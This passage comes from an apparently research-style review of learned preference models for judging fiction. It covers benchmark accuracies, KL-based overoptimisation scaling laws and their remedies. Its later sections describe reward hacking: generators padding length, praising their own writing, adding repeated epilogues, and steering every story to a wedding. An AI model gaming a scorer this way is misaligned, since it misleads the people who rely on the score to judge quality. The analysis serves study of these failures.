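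BLEU also worked as a reward. Chang and colleagues trained three language models on 5,000 prompts, most of them related to writing, using either BLEU or the smaller preference model as the reward. Averaged over four benchmarks, the three models scored 44.6, 33.8 and 32.2 when trained with BLEU, and 45.9, 36.2 and 31.6 when trained with the preference model. BLEU was also up to 48 times faster to compute. People who compared the outputs found them about equally good.

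BLEU may therefore be enough for a team that wants a small model to answer more like a large one. It is less useful to a team whose model is already the best available, because there are no better answers to imitate. These results also don't establish whether BLEU is enough for fiction, where a strong model's story about the stolen bicycle is only one of many possible stories.

Premise 4 holds only in a restricted form. Preference models usually predict people's choices better than formulas do when the people, instructions and kinds of output resemble those in the training data. Their lead over a good reference-based metric can be small, and it can disappear once the score is used as a reward. Formulas such as ROUGE can lose their value as generators improve, and so can preference models without fresh comparisons. Anyone who adopts a preference model therefore needs to collect new human judgements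 for each new generation of outputs, if only to check that the score still works.

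## Predicting which story or poem readers prefer

Spotting errors is not enough to judge fiction or poetry, because two stories for the same prompt may both be fluent and free of contradictions, and readers may still clearly prefer one. Two large benchmarks test whether models can predict such preferences, and their results seem to conflict. In one, small scalar models do well, and written reasoning makes a judge less accurate. In the other, scalar models do little better than guessing, and the best judge is one that reasons.

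### LitBench: votes on Reddit stories

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post prompts, others reply with short stories, and readers upvote the ones they like. Early replies have more time to collect votes, so the researchers paired two stories only if the more popular one was posted later. The two vote counts had to differ by at least 25%. Each story needed at least 10 upvotes and 50 words, and could not be longer than 2,048 tokens.

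In the pairs that passed these filters, the more popular story was longer 65% of the time, so always picking the longer story would have been a fairly good hand-written metric. Fein and colleagues removed pairs until the more popular story was as likely to be shorter as longer. This left 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onwards.

Discarding so much data improved the results. A small scalar model trained on 395,000 pairs without the rule about posting times levelled off at 65% accuracy on the test pairs. Another, trained on 1.03 million pairs with that rule but without the length balancing, levelled off at 70% and had a strong tendency to score longer stories higher. The test pairs had gone through the same filters as the final training set, which gave models trained on that set some advantage.

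The researchers also read 50 pairs to see how the winners differed from the losers. Popular stories often had an unexpected twist or a good joke, while many of the others felt dry or were hard to follow. A few losing stories had grammatical errors, but these didn't generally distinguish them from the winners.

| Judge | Accuracy on LitBench |
|---|---|
| Scalar model trained on LitBench (8 billion parameters) | 78% |
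| Generative judge trained to answer only "A" or "B" | 78% |
| Generative judge trained to reason first | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | 73% |
| DeepSeek-R1, prompted | 71% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 58% |

The prompted judges had no training on the stories, but Fein and colleagues wrote several prompts and kept the one that worked best for each family of models on 500 training pairs. Some of these prompts told the judge to pick the better story, and others told it to pick the one that would get more upvotes.

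To test whether the trained scalar model had learned anything beyond the habits of Reddit users, the researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts. For each prompt, 10 to 13 crowd workers compared the stories the model scored highest and lowest. They chose the highest-scoring story 57% of the time and the lowest-scoring one 41%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

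The 57% isn't directly comparable with the 78% on Reddit stories. Each LitBench pair has a single label that sums up many votes, whereas the 57% is a share of individual choices, for which the highest achievable figure is lower. Still, these were the stories for which the model's scores differed most, so a larger majority would have been better evidence that the model works.

### WritingPreferenceBench: scores from trained annotators

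*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces WritingPreferenceBench, which tests taste separately from error detection. Two creative-writing instructors drafted tasks in 51 categories, and 20 language models each wrote five responses to every task. An automated screen removed about 15% of the responses because they had serious grammatical errors, contained factual inconsistencies or ignored the prompt.

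The team then hired 11 annotators through an annotation service and trained them for eight hours. The annotators scored each response from 0 (incoherent or irrelevant) to 3 (creative and good enough to publish). The team paired two responses if their scores differed by at least one point and at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better. The finished benchmark has 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese pairs.

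Its categories include CVs, product manuals and meeting minutes as well as poems and fantasy stories, a wider range than "creative writing" suggests. The preferred English responses averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched for length. The medians are much closer, at 962 and 792, so some very long preferred responses account for most of the gap.

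| Model | Type | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Scalar | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Scalar | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | Scalar | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | Scalar | 46.8% | 51.2% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Reasoning judge | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Reasoning judge | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning judge | 81.8% | 73.3% |

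The scalar models averaged 52.7% over the two languages, and 14 prompted language models averaged 53.9%. The paper's abstract contrasts these figures with 81.8% for generative judges, but that is one judge's score in one language. The other two judges of the same type scored 57% and 63% in English. The discussion section gives the best accuracy across both languages as 62.5%, which appears to leave out the strongest judge in the table.

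The strongest judge's English score for scriptwriting, 85.9%, does not correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 23 pairs, though nearly every other model's score does. The figure may be an average over several runs or a mistake.

One row of the scalar results is probably a copying error. AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-27B have the same English score in seven of the eight groups of categories and differ by one point in the eighth, which would almost never happen with two unrelated models. AceMath is also a reward model for mathematics, a strange choice for judging prose. Leaving out both rows raises the scalar average only to 54.7%, so the low average doesn't depend on them. But RM-Mistral scores 62.6% in English, which is far above what guessing would produce on 1,200 pairs and equals the score of a reasoning judge twice its size.

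Ying and colleagues also emphasise how much each model's accuracy varies between genres. On Chinese poetry, for example, AceMath scored 18% and Skywork-Gemma scored 82%. The gaps between the scores imply that there were only 11 Chinese poetry pairs, so AceMath got two right and Skywork-Gemma got nine. English poetry has about 25 pairs. WritingPreferenceBench therefore provides very little evidence on poems, and LitBench contains only stories.

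### Newer judges on the same texts

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent language models as judges of several kinds of long text. Its benchmark, LongJudgeBench, includes 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench. Each model judged every pair twice, once in each order, and its accuracy is the average over both orders.

A judge that always picks the first text will contradict itself when the order changes, and it will be right in exactly one of the two orders. This lets us calculate each judge's accuracy on the pairs where it gave the same answer both times, shown in the last column below.

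| Judge | Accuracy, both orders | Pairs with contradictory verdicts | Accuracy on the remaining pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning on | 64% | 21% | 68% |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning off | 62% | 16% | 64% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59% | 18% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max | 59% | 43% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58% | 62% | 72% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 56% | 11% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 46% | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 51% | 79% | 55% |

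DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6 have similar overall accuracies for different reasons. DeepSeek's verdict depended on the order of the two texts in most pairs. When it chose the same text in both orders, it agreed with the annotators 72% of the time, though those may have been the easier pairs. Kimi's verdict rarely changed with the order, so order doesn't explain its low accuracy. Its preferences are fairly stable but often differ from the annotators'.

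A small experiment in *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) also found that a prompted judge could be consistent and still disagree with reviewers. Reviewers compared 30 pairs of texts, one reviewer per pair, and could declare a tie. The judge agreed with them in 19 pairs about which text followed its instructions better, but in only 12 about which was the better piece of creative writing. Yet reversing the order of the texts changed its verdicts on creative quality less often than its verdicts on instructions.

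Length doesn't seem to make these texts harder to judge. When Chen and colleagues sorted the WritingPreferenceBench pairs by length, accuracy didn't fall for longer texts, and some judges did better on them. General ability doesn't reliably predict agreement with readers, since GPT-5.2 did worse than the much smaller Qwen3-32B. Stronger models than these have appeared since, and they may agree with readers more often.

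### Training on the right kind of story

Fein and colleagues trained their scalar models on tens of thousands of pairs from the same forum as the test pairs, while Ying and colleagues tested ready-made scalar models trained for general use or for mathematics. If the training data explain the difference in results, ready-made models should do worse on LitBench too, and scalar models should improve on other story benchmarks after training on stories.

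Ready-made models fall short on LitBench. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six public preference models and judges, which scored between 57% and 70%. The best was UltraRM-13B, a fairly old scalar model, so a scalar design is not a handicap in itself.

The other half of the prediction also holds. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark in which a judge picks the best of four stories, so guessing scores 25%. General-purpose scalar models scored between 15% and 50%, and the best prompted judge, GPT-4o, scored 66.3%. A model with 8 billion parameters that Xia and colleagues trained on about 100,000 pairs of stories scored 75.0%. GPT-4o's score may be somewhat inflated, because language models voted on the best story before people checked the result.

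Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *UniCreative*, trained generative judges on LitBench's training pairs and 6,000 pairs of short greetings. The largest of these scored 80.7% on LitBench. (The results table describes its figures as agreement with commercial judges, but the scores it gives for Claude and other models are the ones that Fein and colleagues measured against votes, so the description is probably wrong.)

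| Starting model | Test | Before training | After training | Training pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Fein and colleagues | LitBench | 58% | 78% | LitBench only |
| Qwen3-4B, Wei and colleagues | LitBench | 67% | 80% | LitBench and greetings |
| Qwen3-4B, Li, Wang and colleagues | LitBench | 63% | 63–66% | A mix of subjects, including LitBench |
| Qwen3-8B, Xia and colleagues | Best of four stories | 54% | 75% | Stories only |

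The two Qwen3-4B rows are especially informative because the starting model is the same. Training mostly on LitBench raised accuracy by 13 points, while training on 60,000 pairs that mixed LitBench with mathematics, code, safety and general chat raised it by at most 3. The teams also used different training methods, so the mixture may not account for all of the difference. But a developer who wants a judge of fiction shouldn't expect a few stories in a general dataset to be enough.

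For fiction, premise 4 depends heavily on having many choices by similar readers about similar stories. Without such data, a scalar model may predict preferences barely better than chance.

### Does written reasoning help?

Fein and colleagues concluded that reasoning adds noise to literary judgements, but Ying and colleagues concluded that good judgement probably requires it. Neither experiment is strong enough to resolve this disagreement.

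In LitBench, the judges that reasoned did worse than judges that gave only a letter, although both kinds trained on the same pairs. The reasoning judges learned by imitating explanations from GPT-4.1, which was itself right only 70% of the time as a prompted judge. Their lower accuracy of 72% may therefore reflect poor explanations, but Fein and colleagues didn't test this with explanations from a better source. They did find that judges were right noticeably more often when their explanations discussed the plot, while most other features of the text made little difference.

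WritingPreferenceBench has no two models that differ only in whether they reason, since its reasoning judges and scalar models also have different starting models and training. All three RM-R1 judges reason before they answer, so reasoning can't explain why one scored 82% in English and another 57%. Among the 14 prompted models, Ying and colleagues found almost no correlation between reasoning ability and accuracy. OpenAI's o3, a strong reasoning model at the time, scored 48% in English.

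Chen and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison by testing Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off. Accuracy was 61.6% without reasoning and 63.9% with it, a gain too small to distinguish from chance with 263 pairs. Reasoning also made the judge slightly more sensitive to the order of the texts.

Later results on LitBench are mixed on whether judges do better when they reason in writing before answering. Li, Wang and colleagues found that a reasoning judge from the RM-R1 family scored 65.1%, nearly 5 points below UltraRM. The most accurate judge, from Wei and colleagues, lists criteria suited to the prompt and applies them before answering. But its starting model was newer than those in the original LitBench experiments, and Wei and colleagues report no version trained to answer without criteria, so the criteria may have contributed little.

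The quality of a judge's reasoning may matter more than whether it reasons at all. Li, Wang and colleagues trained judges with an extra reward for critiques that covered the points a human critic would raise. For a judge built on Gemma 3 12B, removing this reward lowered LitBench accuracy from 69.6% to 67.2%. But training the same starting model with DPO, which doesn't grade the critique's content, reached 69.3%. Better critiques help anyone who wants to check a judge's reasons, but so far they have made judges little more accurate on stories than simpler training does.

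In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), two judges that write criteria before deciding scored 60.3% and 63.2% on WritingPreferenceBench, close to RM-Mistral's 62.6%. Unless other researchers reproduce the 81.8% result, the evidence doesn't support choosing a judge of fiction on the basis that it reasons.

### Why untrained judges find one benchmark harder

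Training on similar stories can't explain all of the difference in scores between LitBench and WritingPreferenceBench. Both studies prompted two of the same language models to act as judges, without special training for either benchmark. DeepSeek-R1 scored 71% on LitBench and 49% on the English pairs of WritingPreferenceBench, while OpenAI's o4-mini scored 70% and 57%. Something else must make WritingPreferenceBench harder for these models, and there are several possible causes.

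One difference is who supplied the labels. Reddit readers vote for whatever entertains them, while Ying and colleagues' annotators followed detailed guidelines for each genre. Language models may be better at predicting what is popular on Reddit because they were trained on so much web text. This is a guess, because neither team had both groups judge the same texts.

Both sets of labels are also indirect. Reddit users voted on stories and the annotators scored responses one at a time, so nobody chose between the two texts in a pair. Bansal and colleagues found that preferences inferred from separate ratings of chatbot answers often differ from direct choices. This difference might limit accuracy on both benchmarks, but it doesn't explain why one is harder.

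The instructions differed too. Fein and colleagues selected their prompts for accuracy, some of which mentioned upvotes. Ying and colleagues asked every model to consider creativity, style and emotional resonance. Wording can affect the results. In a pilot for *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), a basic competence check worked when judges were asked for the "better" text but failed when they were asked for the more "creative" one.

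Another possible explanation is who wrote the texts. People wrote the stories in LitBench, while language models wrote everything in WritingPreferenceBench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was right 73% of the time on the Reddit stories but did no better than chance on stories by GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. This result fits the idea that machine-written stories are harder to tell apart, perhaps because they are more alike. But the test on the GPT stories also used crowd workers' choices instead of Reddit votes, and the trained model had selected the pairs, so the source of the stories may not be responsible.

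The selection of pairs seems a less likely explanation, because both teams left out near-ties, which should make the remaining pairs easier. The length difference between winners and losers in WritingPreferenceBench should also have helped any judge biased towards long texts, yet most judges did badly.

### Whose taste the labels represent

Neither benchmark tests how well a model predicts the taste of professional writers or editors. LitBench's labels come from Reddit users, who tend to be male and educated, according to surveys that Fein and colleagues cite. The annotators whom Ying and colleagues call experts qualified through a test of critiquing sample texts and a questionnaire about genres, both of which someone can pass without having published a story.

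The distinction could matter a lot for machine-written fiction. Xia and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which stories by language models were three to ten times less likely to pass expert evaluation than stories by professional authors. In some items of their own benchmark, a person wrote the preferred story and language models wrote the rejected ones. Existing judges did significantly worse on these items than on those where language models wrote all four stories.

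The cause of this apparent bias towards machine writing is unclear. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* found that training language models to be assistants barely changed how much they favoured predictable stories as judges, although this training makes their own prose more predictable and so might be expected to teach them that preference. A developer who wants a program to write as well as a good author needs to test the judge on human-written stories too, because a judge can be accurate on machine-written pairs and still have this bias.

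## What happens when outputs are optimised for the learned score

Premise 5 in the argument for replacement is that the score still reflects quality when outputs are optimised for it. High pairwise accuracy doesn't establish this, because researchers measure accuracy on ordinary outputs, while optimisation selects the highest scores, including those that are high by mistake. Strong optimisation also moves a generator towards outputs that were rare in the preference model's training data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) explains that superficial signs of quality can dominate the score for such outputs.

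### Measuring how far a generator has moved

Researchers usually measure the amount of optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the generator $\pi$ and its starting version $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For a prompt $x$,

$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

This grows as $\pi$ concentrates on outputs that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ rarely produced. Reinforcement learning from preferences usually pursues the penalised goal that DPO starts from, which is to maximise

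$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

where the first average is over prompts and the generator's outputs, the second is over prompts, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Developers hope that the penalty will keep the generator among outputs that the preference model can judge.

Best-of-N selection has no penalty to set, because its KL depends only on N. Let $u$ be the share of the starting generator's outputs that score below a given output. For a random output, $u$ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. For the best of N, its density is $N u^{N-1}$, so if there are no ties

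$$\text{KL} = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \ln\left(N u^{N-1}\right) du = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

This gives 1.84 for N = 16 and 5.91 for N = 1,000. Once N is large, multiplying it by ten adds only about 2.3.

### The rise and fall of true quality

Stiennon and colleagues found that people's preference for summaries fell while the learned score kept rising, but mapping this effect in detail would have taken a very large number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first systematic study of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a preference model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs. Gao and colleagues trained smaller preference models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model for a proxy's score and used the gold model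 to evaluate its outputs.

The gold score rose at first and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, two simple formulas fitted its gain over the starting point:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d)$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $a$ represents how quickly quality rises at first, and $b$ how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it later.

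Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-N, $a - 2bd = 0$, so the peak is at $d = a/2b$ and its height is $a^2/4b$. For reinforcement learning, $a - b\ln d - b = 0$, so the peak is at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and its height is $b$ times that distance. Best-of-N loses its whole gain at twice its peak distance, and reinforcement learning loses its whole gain at $e$ (about 2.7) times its peak distance.

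Suppose that $a = 4b$ for some proxy under best-of-N. Quality peaks at $d = 2$, or a KL of 4, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 outputs. Losing the whole gain would require a KL of 16, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 24 million. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because each training step starts from the generator that the previous step produced.

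Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less satisfactory near the start, where its slope is infinite. Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so developers could optimise harder before quality fell. More training data generally helped too, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger generator gained less from optimisation because it started better, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL as a smaller generator's.

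Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so KL is a poor way to compare the two methods. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead, the curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

The gold model made the experiment affordable, but it was an unusually convenient substitute for human judges because its labels were consistent and it had the same basic design as the proxies. People are less consistent, and their choices may also differ from what they really want, which is a separate source of error that the experiment couldn't capture.

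Training a generator directly on the pairs doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning formula to such methods, using GPT-4's choices to measure quality. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic in KL, although a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well.

### How much optimisation the data can support

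Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the true quality of outputs follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. After $M$ comparisons and a movement of $K$ in KL, the average gain in quality can't exceed

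$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K,\ \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The limit from $K$ applies even to a perfect judge. For best-of-16, where $K$ is 1.84, the limit is $1.92\sigma$, and a perfect judge would gain $1.77\sigma$. The limit from $M$ comes from the information available to the judge. $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ outputs, and only a share $p$ of those suit a given prompt. Because the qualities are independent in this model, the comparisons contain no information about outputs that were not compared.

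The two limits suggest how hard to optimise against the learned score. Ten times as many comparisons would justify at most about 2.3 more units of KL, which for best-of-N means at most about ten times as many candidates. The formula explains why gains run out, but because it gives only an upper bound on the gain, it doesn't explain why quality falls.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, used it to select among up to 8,192 outputs, and recorded the highest gold score reached at any N. A straight line in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks when the gold model's labels had no noise, and about 95% to 96% when random noise changed about a third of the labels. Results were similar when they reweighted the outputs to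 imitate reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but they did not train a generator.

The exact shape of the curve is less certain than those percentages suggest, because each fit had only ten points and two free constants. For the smallest proxy, $\ln M$ fitted almost as well as $\sqrt{\ln M}$ without noise and slightly better with noise. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted far worse, so the finding that returns diminish sharply is secure. On the fitted curve, going from 150,000 to 300,000 comparisons adds about three quarters as much quality as going from 600 to 1,200, at 250 times the labelling cost.

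Only 8 of the 128 test prompts asked for creative writing, and the rule may work less well for fiction. A developer can't find the peak by looking up the gold score at every N, as Aouad and colleagues did, because with human judges each check would need new judgements.

### Why quality can fall

Ordinary random errors make a score less useful, but they don't make quality fall. Suppose the true quality of a generator's outputs follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a bell-shaped score has a correlation of 0.6 with quality. This score picks the better of two random outputs 70% of the time, about as often as many of the preference models described earlier.

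The highest of 16 scores is, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Because quality rises by 0.6 for each unit of score, the chosen output is 0.6 × 1.77 = 1.06 better than average. The highest of 1,000 scores averages 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a gain of 1.94. Sampling more outputs therefore keeps raising expected quality, but by less each time. Gao and colleagues use a similar argument to show that simple random error can't explain their curves.

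A different score might rank outputs perfectly except for one in every 1,000. Those outputs are of exactly average quality, but some feature raises their scores above those of all other outputs. This score would rank 99.9% of random pairs correctly. The table gives the average gain in true quality from selecting with each score.

| N | Perfect score | 70% accurate, ordinary errors | 99.9% accurate, rare large errors |
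|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.06 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.50 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.94 | 1.19 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 2.31 | 0.00 |

At N = 16, the third score is almost perfect. At N = 1,000, it is worse than the score that misranks three pairs in ten, because the candidates have a 63% chance of including at least one overrated output. By N = 10,000, selection almost always picks an overrated output, and the gain has vanished. A test on a few thousand random pairs would hardly have detected the problem.

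*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models the score as true quality plus an error and proves that the effect of selecting for high scores depends on how likely very large errors are. An error distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above $t$ eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential $e^{-ct}$. Suppose the errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail. Then, as the score threshold rises, the average quality of outputs above it returns to that of unselected outputs, because an extreme score almost certainly results from an extreme error. If the errors are light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit, average quality can instead rise without limit.

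A KL penalty doesn't solve the problem when the learned score's errors are heavy-tailed. The generator can very occasionally produce a greatly overrated output and otherwise behave as before. If the overrating is large enough, this can raise the average score by any amount while the KL divergence stays close to zero and quality hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues prove that such generators exist, though training wouldn't necessarily find them.

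They found no clear sign of heavy tails in the two preference models they examined. For one of them, they also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Producing the highest-scoring of these 1% of the time would have required about 13 units of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. Light-tailed errors can still do harm if they depend on quality, as they usually do in practice.

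Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in their experiment mainly to a relationship that holds among ordinary outputs but not elsewhere. For example, longer answers might always be better within the training data, so the proxy learns to give them higher scores. Optimisation then produces answers longer than any in the data, where the extra length either doesn't help or makes the answer worse.

### Length, self-praise and wedding parties

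Length is the best-documented exploit. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used reinforcement learning to train a language model in three settings: long answers to general questions (WebGPT), answers to technical questions (Stack) and conversations (RLCD). The average output grew from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. To separate the effect of length from other changes, they compared the scores of outputs of similar length before and after training. By this measure, longer outputs accounted for 98% of the increase in score on WebGPT, 47% on Stack and 73% on RLCD.

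They then replaced the preference model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length $L$:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

This metric is about as crude as a hand-written quality metric can be, yet it did about as well as the learned reward. Language models used in place of human judges preferred its outputs to the starting model's 56% of the time on WebGPT (58% for the learned reward), 59% on Stack (58%) and 64% on RLCD (63%).

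These judges may have favoured long answers, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, choosing the longest of eight outputs from the starting model gave longer answers than training on the length formula did, yet the judges preferred them only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged padding by repetition, so the model lengthened its answers with more description instead.

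In creative writing, a generator can also earn a higher score by adding comments about its own work. *Writing-Zero* (2025) compared training with a scalar preference model to training with a generative judge that compares outputs. With the scalar model, responses averaged 1,872 in length, of which 417 was unnecessary explanation or praise of the piece just written. With the generative judge, the figures were 1,292 and 58. The training algorithms also differed, so the type of judge may not account for all of the gap.

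*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) records exploits that appeared during training on stories. By step 15, stories contained stray foreign characters and broken phrases. By step 45, some ran past 2,500 words, with repeated epilogues and jumps forward in time that added no new conflict. A penalty introduced at step 50 targeted sentimental endings that restated the theme over several paragraphs and closed on a poetic line. Epilogues may well improve some stories, which is presumably why the preference model came to reward them, but a generator that has learned they are rewarded can add one to every story.

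*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at OpenAI led by Paul Christiano accidentally over-optimised a language model for positive sentiment. The model steered every story towards a wedding party, whatever the prompt. The transitions were usually reasonable, but in at least one case the model ended the story, inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

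Christiano attributes the failure to a preference model that was a weak predictor of sentiment and was probably more confident about weddings than about other happy events. A wedding therefore scored highest however the story began. A person reading only one of the stories might have accepted it as happy, and the failure was obvious only across many prompts.

### How well the remedies work

A stronger KL penalty is the simplest remedy, but in Gao and colleagues' experiment it was equivalent to stopping training early. The gold score depended on how far the generator had moved, and the penalty only made the score settle sooner. For the same gold score, runs with a penalty had higher proxy scores, so the proxy overstated their quality more. This result may depend on the training settings. The penalty did help with Singhal and colleagues' length formula. Removing the penalty lowered the trained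 model's win rate over the starting model from 56% to 53% on WebGPT and from 64% to 51% on RLCD.

Singhal and colleagues also tried several ways to stop training on a learned reward from making outputs ever longer. The table shows the average output length in tokens, followed by the win rate against standard training.

| Change to training | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard training) | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
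| KL penalty three times as strong | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Rescaling the rewards | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Subtracting a penalty for length | failed | failed | 72, 44% |
| Ignoring overlong outputs | 127, 48% | failed | failed |

"Failed" means that the reward did not rise during training. Rescaling nearly halved output length on WebGPT with almost no loss in win rate, but it did badly on RLCD. None of the changes worked in all three settings. The judges' own preference for longer outputs may make the remedies look worse than they were.

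Correcting the preference model for length, instead of the training goal, can show how little else the model has learned. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the WebGPT pairs so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the preference model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%. Fein and colleagues trained a model on length-balanced pairs of stories and it reached 78%, so the success of the correction depends on whether the pairs contain something other than length to learn. Correcting for length also doesn't prevent other exploits. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that a length correction in direct training on pairs failed to relieve over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

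Another approach is to train several preference models and combine their scores, for instance by averaging them or taking the lowest. This helps when the models make different mistakes. In the earlier bell-curve example, averaging four scores with independent errors would raise the gain from best-of-16 from 1.06 to 1.47. If all four share half of the error variance, the gain is only 1.22, and adding more models cannot raise it above 1.28. Models trained on the same pairs are likely to share errors, such as scoring long outputs too highly.

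Experiments support this. Researchers who repeated Gao and colleagues' experiment with such ensembles reported less over-optimisation and better outputs, even when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Eisenstein and colleagues state in the title of a 2023 paper, cited by Aouad and colleagues, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" the problem.

Fresh labels address the cause more directly. The developer stops after some optimisation, asks people to compare the generator's current outputs, refits the preference model and continues. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their formula for reinforcement learning. If $k$ rounds cover the same total distance $d$, and $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round, the final gain rises by

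$$b\,d \ln k$$

At the distance where a single round would peak, the gain without fresh labels is $bd$, so two rounds would raise it by a fraction ln 2, or 69%. Nobody in the study tested this calculation, and it must break down when the rounds become very short. New comparisons also don't correct random error that remains after refitting. But they are the only one of these remedies that would let a developer discover an exploit nobody had thought of.

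A better judge can delay the decline. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained generators with judges of 1.7 billion parameters and evaluated the results with a much larger one. The larger judge's scores peaked higher and fell less when the training judge reasoned before answering. But with either kind of training judge, the generators eventually earned very high rewards from it while the larger judge's scores went down.

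Premise 5 therefore holds only for a limited amount of optimisation. The limit differs between preference models, generators and methods. The score being optimised does not show when the generator has passed the limit, so a developer has to find it by having people judge samples at intervals during training.

### When a more accurate model is a worse teacher

Developers often choose between preference models by their accuracy on held-out pairs, which may be reasonable within one family of models. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxy models with the same loss on held-out pairs were equally good for selecting the best of 1,000 outputs, regardless of their size and training data.

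Accuracy is a less reliable guide for reinforcement learning because it depends only on the order of the scores, while training also depends on the gaps between them. Suppose one preference model ranks four typical outputs correctly but scores them 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53, using the rest of its range for outputs that the generator almost never produces. Another swaps the middle two but scores the four 0.1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.9. The second model is less accurate but gives the generator a much stronger training signal.

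*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a generator can improve arbitrarily more slowly with a perfectly accurate preference model than with a very inaccurate one. This can happen when the accurate model gives similar scores to the outputs that the generator tends to produce for a prompt, so the variance of the reward is low. The time needed to raise true quality by a given amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times as long. The variance also depends on the generator, so the best preference model for one generator may be a poor choice for another.

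The proofs simplify training, and the comparison between accurate and inaccurate models assumes that each possible output's probability can be adjusted separately. But Razin and colleagues' experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory. In some cases, training on a proxy with high variance gave better results than training on the true reward. This result concerns the speed of learning, and an inaccurate proxy can still be exploited if training continues. The result also doesn't apply to best-of-N, where only the order of the scores matters.

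### Learning to please the grader

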